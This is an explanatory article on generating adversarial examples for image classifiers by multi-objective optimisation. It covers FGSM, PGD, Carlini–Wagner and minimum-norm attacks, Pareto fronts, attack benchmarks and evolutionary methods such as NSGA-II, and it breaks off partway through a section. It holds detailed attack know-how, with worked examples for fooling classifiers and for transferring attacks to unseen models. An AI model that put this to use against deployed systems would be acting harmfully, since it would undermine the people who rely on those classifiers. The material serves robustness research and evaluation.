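# Multi-objective optimisation for generating adversarial examples: attack success, perceptibility and transferability

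## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to optimise several goals at once?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In an example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), the object-recognition neural network VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph as a tiger cat, then labels it as a bus after small, well-chosen changes to the pixel values. People often cannot tell the two pictures apart. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The term dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for image recognition had the same weakness.

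The maker of an adversarial example usually has several goals. The example has to change the label the classifier assigns, and the alteration should be small, or at least hard to notice. Often the example should also fool classifiers that its maker has no access to. An alteration that does well on one goal may do badly on another. Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics that identifies the compromises worth considering when no single choice is best for every goal.

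### Classifier, logits, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x and returns a label. For an image, x is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), with one number per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in this research, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual last steps of such a network. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Researchers treat these numbers as probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest one. Suppose a network has three classes (cat, dog and bus) and gives a picture of a cat the logits 2, 1 and 0.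 Softmax turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the label is "cat".

The loss measures how badly the output fits the true label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class, here −ln 0.665 = 0.41. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes, here 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420. A negative margin means the network's label is wrong. If an altered picture has the logits 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the probabilities become 0.354, 0.528 and 0.118, the loss rises to 1.04 and the margin falls to −0.174.

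Attackers work with losses and margins because misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome, which has no slope to follow. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) explains that misclassification is not differentiable, so a smoother quantity has to replace it.

### The perturbation and its size

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, which gives the adversarial example x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ that an experiment permits. Normally, every number in x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the result is not a valid image. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state both constraints in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*.

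"Size" needs a definition, and there are four in common use.

- The l0 norm counts how many entries of δ are not zero. (For colour images some authors count pixels instead of single colour values.)
- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest single change.

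Take a greyscale image of only four pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and three ways of altering it.

| Perturbation δ | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.025, −0.025, 0.025, −0.025) | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

All three perturbations have the same l2 norm, but the first is the smallest by l0 and l1 and the largest by l∞. Only the third fits an l∞ budget of 0.03, and only the first fits an l0 budget of one pixel. So saying that an attack "needs only a small perturbation" means little without specifying the norm.

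Much of the work on transfer uses l∞. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, sets ε = 16/255. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to 16 steps. Guo and colleagues use 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2 on the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

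*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes can overturn a label. It starts from a purely linear score, the sum of each pixel value multiplied by a weight. If the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the score moves by 0.00028 for four pixel values but by about 10.5 for 150,528, even though no single value changes by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. It shows GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changing its label at ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest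 step an 8-bit image can record.

None of these norms measures what a person sees. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged this in 2016 but used them anyway, because earlier work had used them and there was nothing better. Two perturbations with the same l∞ norm can look quite different, one as faint grain and the other as coloured speckle along the edges of objects. Image-quality metrics are designed to match human judgement more closely, but they are also approximations.

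### What the attacker can see, and which wrong label will do

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the parameters, and can compute gradients. Outsiders rarely have this much knowledge, but according to NIST, white-box attacks are studied mainly because they test a system against the worst case.

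A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Brendel and colleagues divide such attacks by the information they use, and this division is still in use. Score-based attacks use the probabilities or logits that the model returns, and can estimate a gradient from how these scores change when the input changes slightly. Decision-based attacks get only the final label. This is harder, since most small changes to an input leave the label unchanged and so reveal very little. Both kinds require queries, which a real service may charge for or limit. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

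A transfer attack can work without querying the victim, the model under attack. The attacker crafts the example on a surrogate model, with full white-box access, and then tries it on the victim. This can work because models with different designs and training data often make the same mistakes on the same altered inputs, as Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed. Transferability measures how often it works. Some attackers query the victim and train their surrogate on its outputs, while others use several surrogate models and never query the victim.

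An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one particular wrong label, such as "bus" for an image of a cat. Untargeted attacks are usually easier because, as *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, they need only lower the confidence in the correct label, whereas targeted attacks must raise the confidence in a chosen one. Wang and colleagues accordingly allow targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones only 10. Difficulty also varies with the target, so Carlini and Wagner report each attack's results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random.

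### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

Two white-box methods appear throughout this literature. Both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Only the sign of each gradient entry matters. If the gradient for the four-pixel image is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −2.0) and ε = 0.03, the method adds 0.03 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.03 from the others, giving (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87). No other perturbation within the l∞ budget increases a linear loss more, but for a real network the method is only a quick approximation. In 2014 it made a simple classifier of handwritten digits wrong on 99.9% of test images at ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the brightness range,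 so the change is visible, although people can still read the digits easily.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the budget after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard tool.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
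3. Project back: if any value has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest permitted value.

With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, a pixel whose gradient stays positive moves to +0.02, then to +0.04, which the projection cuts to +0.03, and there it stays. A pixel whose gradient changes sign after the first step goes back to 0. The single step of FGSM cannot make that correction. (The method climbs the loss; the word "descent" comes from applying it to the loss with a minus sign.)

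PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from each of two datasets. The peaks lay far apart, but their heights were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence concerns success on the attacked model at a fixed budget and does not carry over to other models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterative FGSM (the same loop, started from the clean image) fooled its own surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. One-step FGSM fooled the surrogate less often (49.2%) but the transformer more often (11.9%). These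 attack success rates are the share of attacked images that a model mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without an attack.

### Several goals at once

PGD optimises one quantity, the loss on one model. To state the wider problem, write the goals as a list of numbers, all of which the attacker wants to make small:

( margin on the attacked model, size or visibility of δ, margin on other models )

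The last entry might be an average over several models. The attacker cannot compute it for models they have never seen, so they have to use further surrogates instead.

Researchers do not always use the full list of goals. Guo and colleagues keep two, margin and norm. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020), an early black-box treatment, optimises whichever conflicting goals the user supplies. *MOS-Attack* (2025) uses the same mathematics more narrowly. Its goals are several loss functions that all stand in for attack success, and perturbation size is not one of them. The term "multi-objective attack" therefore does not specify which goals are traded off against each other.

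Comparing perturbations on several goals requires a new definition of "better". One perturbation Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. A perturbation is Pareto optimal if no permitted perturbation dominates it. The Pareto set contains all Pareto-optimal perturbations, expressed either as altered images or as the changes that produce them. The Pareto front contains the goal values of those perturbations, and with two goals it can be drawn as a curve.

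Here are five invented candidates for one image, scored on l2 size and on margin.

| Candidate | Size of δ (l2) | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | correct |
| B | 0.5 | 0.35 | correct |
| C | 0.8 | 0.40 | correct |
| D | 1.0 | −0.05 | wrong |
| E | 1.5 | −0.40 | wrong |

B dominates C because it is smaller and has a lower margin, so nobody with these two goals has a reason to choose C. Choosing between any two of the others involves a trade-off, because the one with the lower margin is also larger. If these five were the only possible perturbations, the Pareto set would be A, B, D and E, and the Pareto front would be their four pairs of size and margin values.

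The result depends on how one scores success. Guo and colleagues count every negative margin as zero, treating all wrong labels as equally successful. Under that rule, D and E tie on margin, so D dominates E because it is smaller. An attacker who also wants to fool other models may not want that rule. Carlini and Wagner deliberately produced examples that a model mislabels with high confidence and used them to test whether the attack transferred to a second model. For that purpose, E may be preferable despite being larger.

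Candidate A, the unperturbed image, is on the front even though it fails as an attack. This is true for every image and classifier, because only a perturbation of size zero could dominate A, and that would leave the image unchanged. Adding transferability as a goal makes no difference, because A still has the smallest perturbation. Being on the front therefore doesn't show that an attack works. The part of the front an attacker can use starts at the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which is D in the table. If the classifier already mislabels the clean image and negative margins count as zero, A scores zero on both goals and dominates everything else, so the front shrinks to a single point.

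Dominance applies to whole attack methods as well as to single perturbations. Suppose the attacker wants high success rates on both ResNet-50, the surrogate, and the vision transformer. FGSM scores (49.2, 11.9) and iterative FGSM scores (99.6, 7.5), so neither dominates the other. Between these two methods, higher success on the surrogate comes with lower transfer. Wang and colleagues also tested MI-FGSM, which steadies the direction of each step by carrying over part of the earlier ones. It scores (99.9, 14.5) at the same budget, so it dominates both. Comparing only the methods that have been tried may therefore reveal little about the trade-off that the problem itself imposes.

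Comparing methods at one fixed budget also doesn't show how visible their perturbations are. Dai and colleagues therefore vary the budget ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and plot a curve for each method, with success rate on one axis and image quality on the other. They say one attack dominates another if its images look better at the same success rate.

### Three ways to handle several goals

One way to optimise several goals is to combine them into a single number, such as a weighted sum, and minimise it. The attacker has to fix the weights beforehand, and some options may never be selected. For a weighted sum of the raw margins in the table, the minimum is either A or E, never D, whatever the weights.

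Another approach is to optimise one goal and turn the rest into constraints. PGD does this by raising the loss while capping the size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues had done the reverse, looking for the smallest perturbation that produces a given label. Each run gives one compromise, but an attacker can find others by changing the cap. Guo and colleagues trace the front by running a PGD-type attack at ten evenly spaced caps and recording the lowest margin at each. The ideal curve of lowest margin against cap starts at the clean image and never rises, since every perturbation allowed under a small cap is also allowed under a larger one. Where the attack misses the worst perturbation, the measured curve is too high and the model looks more robust than it is.

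The remaining way is to search for the whole front at once. Evolutionary algorithms do this by keeping a population of candidates, varying them, and preferring those that no other member dominates. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, see the advantage in having several compromises available without settling on one formula in advance. The attacker can choose after seeing what is attainable. The search needs no gradients, so it also suits black-box attacks. But it has to run every candidate in every generation through the model, which can rule the method out when queries are limited.

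## How do standard attacks combine success and perturbation size in one formula?

The best-known white-box attacks already solve a problem with two goals. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write it in one line:

minimise ( L(x + δ), ‖δ‖ ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, and L is a loss signed so that lower is better for the attacker. L is high while the classifier gives the right label and falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong one. Gradient descent minimises a single number, so every attack has to reduce this pair to one quantity. The Carlini–Wagner attack adds the two together, PGD lowers L while capping ‖δ‖, and minimum-norm attacks shrink ‖δ‖ while requiring a wrong label.

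### The Carlini–Wagner attack: a weighted sum

For the l2 norm, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where c is a positive weight. In a targeted attack, f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, and it cannot fall below zero. It is therefore positive until the classifier returns the target label and zero from then on, so the sum offers no reward for going further. An optional setting κ lowers that floor to −κ. The attack then continues until the target's logit leads by κ, which is how Carlini and Wagner made the high-confidence examples for their transfer test.

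Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar sum in 2013, with cross-entropy in place of f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the misclassification term on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The worst, cross-entropy, produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Near the clean image, the probability of the target class hardly changes, so the attack moves only if c is enormous. A little further out, the slope grows exponentially, and the same c makes the size term negligible. In their measurements, the slope rose from about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, an increase of roughly half a million times. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c can work throughout.

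The choice of c still decides what comes out. Take the invented candidates from the earlier table, and let their margins, with negative ones counted as zero, stand in for f. (Candidate C is missing here because B dominates it.)

| Weight c | A (unchanged) | B (still correct) | D (just wrong) | E (clearly wrong) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.25 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 2.25 | B |
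| 3 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 2.25 | D |

If the weight is too small, the attack does nothing or stops before the label changes. It switches to D at c ≈ 2.14, but an attacker cannot know this value in advance. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find it. They keep one weight that fails and one that succeeds, try a value between them, and repeat. They ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

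In the table, any weight above 2.14 gives D. In a real attack, too large a weight c can give a worse result, because the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of perturbation size. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. For 70% of images, the smallest weight that worked gave a result within 5% of the best over all weights, and for 98% the result was within 30%.

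A weight tuned on one image is of little use on the next. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best weight for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Attacks on classifiers trained on adversarial examples often needed higher weights.

### PGD: a cap on the size

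PGD has no weight to tune. Rony and colleagues point out that finding the worst loss within a fixed budget is also easier than finding the smallest perturbation that works. The budget and the permitted range of pixel values are both conditions on δ alone, so a simple projection can restore them after each step, but no such projection exists for the condition that the classifier must return a wrong label.

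If raw margins count, a budget of 0.5 gives B among the invented candidates, 1.0 gives D and 1.5 gives E. A sweep over ε, like the one by Guo and colleagues, therefore traces the front point by point, with a new run for each value. An attacker who cares only about the smallest budget that works can instead search over ε for each image, as Cinà and colleagues did to compare PGD-type attacks with minimum-norm ones.

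### Minimum-norm attacks: the point where the label flips

Rony and colleagues adjust the budget during the run instead. At every step, their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), shrinks the budget by 5% if the current image fools the classifier and grows it by 5% if not. DDN also takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales δ so that its l2 norm equals the new budget. Near the boundary between two labels, successes and failures alternate. Each such pair multiplies the budget by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search keeps moving slowly towards the original image. DDN returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier.

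In 2018, DDN was much faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with any wrong label allowed, the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours and reached a mean l2 norm of 0.469. DDN with 300 steps took half an hour and reached 0.375. Both attacks succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations, with a mean norm of 1.396 against 1.424 for DDN with 1,000 steps, but it needed about 54,000 gradient computations.

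DDN works only for l2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to l0, l1 and l∞. Its attack, FMN, trims δ when it exceeds the budget but never stretches it to fit, because stretching hampers the search when few pixels may change. FMN also estimates the distance at which the predicted class changes. If the true class leads by 2 logits and the lead falls by 4 per unit of distance, the change should occur about 0.5 away, so FMN sets its first budget to about 0.5. After the first success, it shrinks and grows the budget by ever smaller fractions.

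Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet classifiers, using one small budget for each of three norms and 1,000 queries per attack. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The widest gap was under l1 on VGG16, where FMN succeeded 39.8% of the time and PGD 30.4%. FMN did slightly worse than the other attacks against some hardened digit classifiers, possibly because their gradients are noisy or flat around the clean image.

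A single run of a minimum-norm attack also gives the success rate at every budget. If the smallest perturbation found for an image has size 0.3, the attack succeeds on that image at any budget of 0.3 or more. Sorting these sizes over a thousand images gives the full curve of success rate against budget. The curve describes the dataset, but for each image the attack has found only one point on the trade-off between margin and size, the point where the margin reaches zero.

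### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose an attacker has three candidates and wants both of their costs to be low.

| Candidate | Costs | Equal-weight sum | Tchebycheff value, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Q | (6, 6) | 6 | 3 |
| R | (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |

None of P, Q and R dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. Yet minimising a weighted sum of the two objectives never gives Q. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the sums are 10(1 − w) for P, 6 for Q and 10w for R. The sums for P and R add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less, which is below Q's 6.

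On a plot with one objective on each axis, candidates with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum moves that line towards the origin until it touches the last candidate. Q lies farther from the origin than the line from P to R, so the last candidate touched is always P or R. A front that bulges away from the origin is concave, and one that bulges towards it is convex. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that a single front can have both concave and convex parts.

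The general result appears in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a work on engineering design. Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal solution. If the permitted set and all the goals are convex, every Pareto-optimal solution can also be found with some choice of weights. A neural network's loss is not convex in the image, so attackers have no such guarantee, and the Pareto front may have concave stretches.

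Whether a stretch of the front is concave also depends on how perturbation size is measured. In the table of weights above, which uses the squared l2 norm, B has the lowest sum for c between 1 and 2.14. With the plain l2 norm, B never has the lowest sum, because A's is lowest up to c ≈ 1.67 and D's is lowest from there on. Squaring keeps the sizes in the same order, so it leaves dominance unchanged, but it changes the front's curvature.

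The Carlini–Wagner attack can still target the smallest successful perturbation. Because f never falls below zero, that perturbation is an end of the front, like R in the example, and a large enough weight selects it. A weighted sum may miss the compromises between the ends. These matter more when the second goal is transferability or visibility, because neither has an obvious level at which the attacker is satisfied.

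The Tchebycheff rule, another form of scalarisation, does find them. It judges each candidate by its worst weighted cost:

minimise the largest of λᵢ · ( fᵢ(x) − zᵢ* ) over all goals i

The λᵢ are weights that add up to 1, and fᵢ(x) is the cost of x on goal i. The ideal point z* lists the best value attainable on each goal separately, here (0, 0). With equal weights, P and R each score 0.5 × 10 = 5 and Q scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, so Q is the best of the three. According to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, every Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some choice of weights, whatever the shape of the front. *SURF* (2026) compares the Tchebycheff rule with a weighted sum on two artificial concave fronts, one of them a quarter circle. With evenly spaced weights, the weighted sum produced only the two ends of each front, while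 the Tchebycheff rule produced 16 different points.

Minimising the second objective while capping the first at 6 also gives Q. PGD with a sweep over ε therefore does not share the weakness of the weighted sum.

The drawback of the Tchebycheff rule is speed. Its slope jumps whenever a different goal becomes the worst one, and gradient descent then tends to zigzag. In the worst case for convex problems, a tenfold gain in precision takes about 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times for a smooth function. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

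μ · ln( Σ exp( λᵢ ( fᵢ(x) − zᵢ* ) / μ ) )

which approaches the true maximum as μ shrinks. With μ = 1 it gives Q a value of 3.69 and P and R 5.01 each, so the choice stays the same.

### How close do gradient attacks come to the best known trade-off?

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, seven of which had some defence. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier per image. Nobody knows the true smallest perturbation for each image, so they used the smallest one found by any of the attacks as the reference. An attack's optimality score measures how close it comes to this reference across all perturbation budgets, based on the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. A score of 100% means the attack matched the reference at every budget.

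The best scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for l0, 93.2% for l1, 92.9% for l2 and 97.6% for l∞. Under l2, DDN tied for first with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Among the top attacks, it therefore made little difference whether an attack minimised the perturbation size directly or capped it and searched over caps. One-step FGSM scored 62.9% under l∞. The Carlini–Wagner attack missed the top five under l2, but 2,000 passes allow only a limited search over c.

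Details of the code mattered more than the choice of formula. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in another library. That library restarts the attack five times by default, so the attack runs out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under l∞, two versions of APGD with different default losses scored 97% and 39.1%. An attack's weak result may therefore be due to its code rather than its formula. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same benchmark to choose attacks for robustness tests.

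No single attack reached 100%, which suggests that combining several would help. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack raised the score most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The rival was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the usual standard for robustness rankings. These are the mean scores on the 13 test classifiers:

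| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 12,000 queries | Classifiers where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| l2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| l∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The comparison somewhat favours the combinations. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack's score is lower than it should be. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, at most about 7,000 per image at its standard budgets, compared with 12,000 for the combinations. At those budgets, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 pairings of classifier and norm, but in only 5 of the 13 pairings under l∞.

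These percentages are relative to the attacks in the pool. If none of those attacks found the smallest perturbation, every score is too high. The pool also contains only gradient attacks, which can fail against defences that hide or distort gradients.

### What an explicit multi-objective search could add, and its cost

An explicit multi-objective search seems to gain little over standard attacks when the classifier has usable gradients and the attacker cares only about success and perturbation norm. It is more useful to an attacker who wants several different trade-offs for the same image, or who has further goals such as transferability and low visibility.

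Some methods handle the goals separately at each step. The multiple gradient descent algorithm, which Lin and colleagues describe, computes one gradient per goal and finds their shortest weighted average. A small step against that average improves every goal at once. If the average is zero, no small step can do so, and the algorithm stops. This happens at the clean image, where the squared size of δ is at its minimum and has zero gradient. An attacker therefore has to start the algorithm from a perturbed image or impose success as a constraint.

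Separate gradients also take more computation when the goals are several losses on one model, because each loss needs its own backward pass, while a weighted sum needs only one. With one loss on each of several models, the difference mostly disappears, since even a weighted sum requires a backward pass through every model. Lin and colleagues also cite studies in which many such methods did not clearly beat a well-tuned weighted sum, or even one with random weights. Those studies were about training networks on several tasks, not about attacks.

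The other option is to repeat a scalarised attack with different weights or caps. Finding sixteen compromises at 1,000 queries each would take 16,000 queries per image, more than Scionis and colleagues used in their largest combination. Evolutionary search avoids these repeated runs, though it also requires queries.

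## How do evolutionary algorithms find many trade-offs without gradients?

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidates over many rounds, called generations. In each generation, it makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering old ones, then keeps the better ones.

An algorithm minimising a single objective can rank candidates by that objective's value, but when there are several objectives, many candidates do not dominate one another, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. Most of the multi-objective attacks below take that rule from NSGA-II or MOEA/D, two general-purpose algorithms.

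### One generation of NSGA-II

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced NSGA-II in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Applied to an attack with a population of N perturbations, one generation runs like this:

1. **Selection.** Draw two candidates at random and keep the better one as a parent. Repeat until there are enough parents.
2. **Crossover.** Mix two parents into a child. From the four-pixel perturbations (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) and (0.025, −0.025, 0.025, −0.025), a child might take its outer values from one and its middle values from the other, giving (0.03, −0.025, 0.025, 0).
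3. **Mutation.** Change a few of the child's values at random, for example the third from 0.025 to 0.01.
4. **Evaluation.** Run all N children through the classifier, at one query each, and record how they score on every goal.
5. **Non-dominated sorting.** Pool the N parents and N children. Candidates that nothing in the pool dominates form front 1. Set them aside, and those that nothing remaining dominates form front 2, and so on.
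6. **Survival.** Fill the next population with front 1, then front 2, until a front no longer fits. From that front, keep the candidates with the largest crowding distance.

Crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a candidate on its front. For each goal, the algorithm divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbours by the full range of that goal, then adds up the results across goals. It gives the candidates at the ends of the front an infinite distance, so they always rank first within that front.

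Suppose N is 4, and the pool contains the five invented candidates from earlier plus three new ones, F, G and H.

| Candidate | Size of δ (l2) | Margin | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.73 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.70 |
| G | 1.2 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| E | 1.5 | −0.40 | 1 | infinite |
| C | 0.8 | 0.40 | 2 | not needed |
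| H | 1.1 | 0.30 | 2 | not needed |

B's neighbours are A and F. Their sizes differ by 0.6 out of a range of 1.5, and their margins by 0.40 out of a range of 1.00, so B scores 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. Front 1 has six members for four places, and A, E, B and F survive.

The algorithm has discarded D, the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and only one of the four survivors fools the classifier. Crowding distance favours an even spread along the front, regardless of where the label flips. An attacker who wants working examples can add misclassification as a constraint, and Deb and colleagues give a modified definition of dominance for constrained problems.

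*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that sorts 50 candidates into fronts at each step. For adversarial attacks, the search breaks ties within a front at random, to keep it from settling early on one kind of attack.

### MOEA/D: one candidate for each weighting

*MOEA/D* (Zhang and Li, 2007) splits the problem into many single-goal subproblems and solves them together. Each subproblem applies a scalarisation, such as the Tchebycheff rule, with its own set of weights, and these sets are spaced evenly across the trade-offs between the goals. The population holds the best candidate found so far for each subproblem.

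Subproblems with similar weights should have similar best solutions, so the algorithm shares candidates between them. For each subproblem in turn, it picks two candidates from neighbouring subproblems, meaning those with similar weights, makes a child from them and evaluates it. If the child improves on the best value found so far for any goal, the algorithm updates the ideal point z* with the new value. It then compares the child with the current candidate of each neighbouring subproblem, using that subproblem's weights, and replaces the candidate if the child scores at least as well.

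The earlier candidates P, Q and R have objective values (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), where lower is better. Suppose P is the current candidate for the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), R is the current candidate for (0.1, 0.9), and the algorithm produces Q as a new child. For the equal weights, Q scores 3 and P scores 5, so Q replaces P. For the other two weightings, Q scores 5.4 and the current candidates score 1, so the current candidates stay. The population now covers the middle of the front as well as its ends.

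The spread of the weights keeps the solutions spread out, as crowding distance does in NSGA-II, but only if the goals have comparable scales. A confidence between 0 and 1 has almost no effect on the combined score when the other goal is a number of changed pixels that can reach 50,176. Zhang and Li found that rescaling the goals deals with this. On their continuous test problems, MOEA/D with the Tchebycheff rule did about as well as NSGA-II.

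### Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono: three sets of goals

Black-box attacks had mostly combined their goals in a weighted sum when Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono applied MOEA/D to the problem in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*. As far as they knew, nobody had kept the goals separate before. Their attack uses the labels and confidence scores that the classifier returns. They tried three sets of goals, all to be minimised:

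- the probability of the true class, and the norm of the perturbation;
- the number of changed pixels (l0) and the total change (l1), with the probability of the true class capped;
- the mean and the standard deviation of the true-class probability when someone rotates the image, and the norm of the perturbation.

The l0 and l1 pair addresses a gap in earlier work. Gradient attacks usually alter every pixel slightly, while earlier evolutionary attacks altered one or a few pixels strongly. A front that trades off l0 against l1 should contain all the attacks between these two extremes.

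The standard deviation is needed because a mean can hide failures. Suppose one perturbation gives true-class probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80 at five angles, and another gives 0.20 at every angle. Both average 0.20, but the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0, and the classifier still recognises the first image at one angle. A low standard deviation is not enough, because a perturbation that fails at every angle can also have a low one. Suzuki and colleagues therefore required a true-class probability below 10% without rotation and a mean below 50%.

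The study also used two encodings for a perturbation. The direct encoding has one variable for each pixel or small block of pixels. The other uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine-grained. The search evolves a few shared sets of changes to the wave strengths and picks one set, or none, for each block. For a 224 × 224 image, the variable counts are consistent with 8 × 8 blocks, which would need one choice for each of the 28 × 28 = 784 blocks plus 64 values per set, or 848 variables with one set and 1,424 with ten. The direct encoding used 5,625 variables for the same image, even with 3 × 3 blocks and changes to brightness only.

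There were four experiments, on seven images in all.

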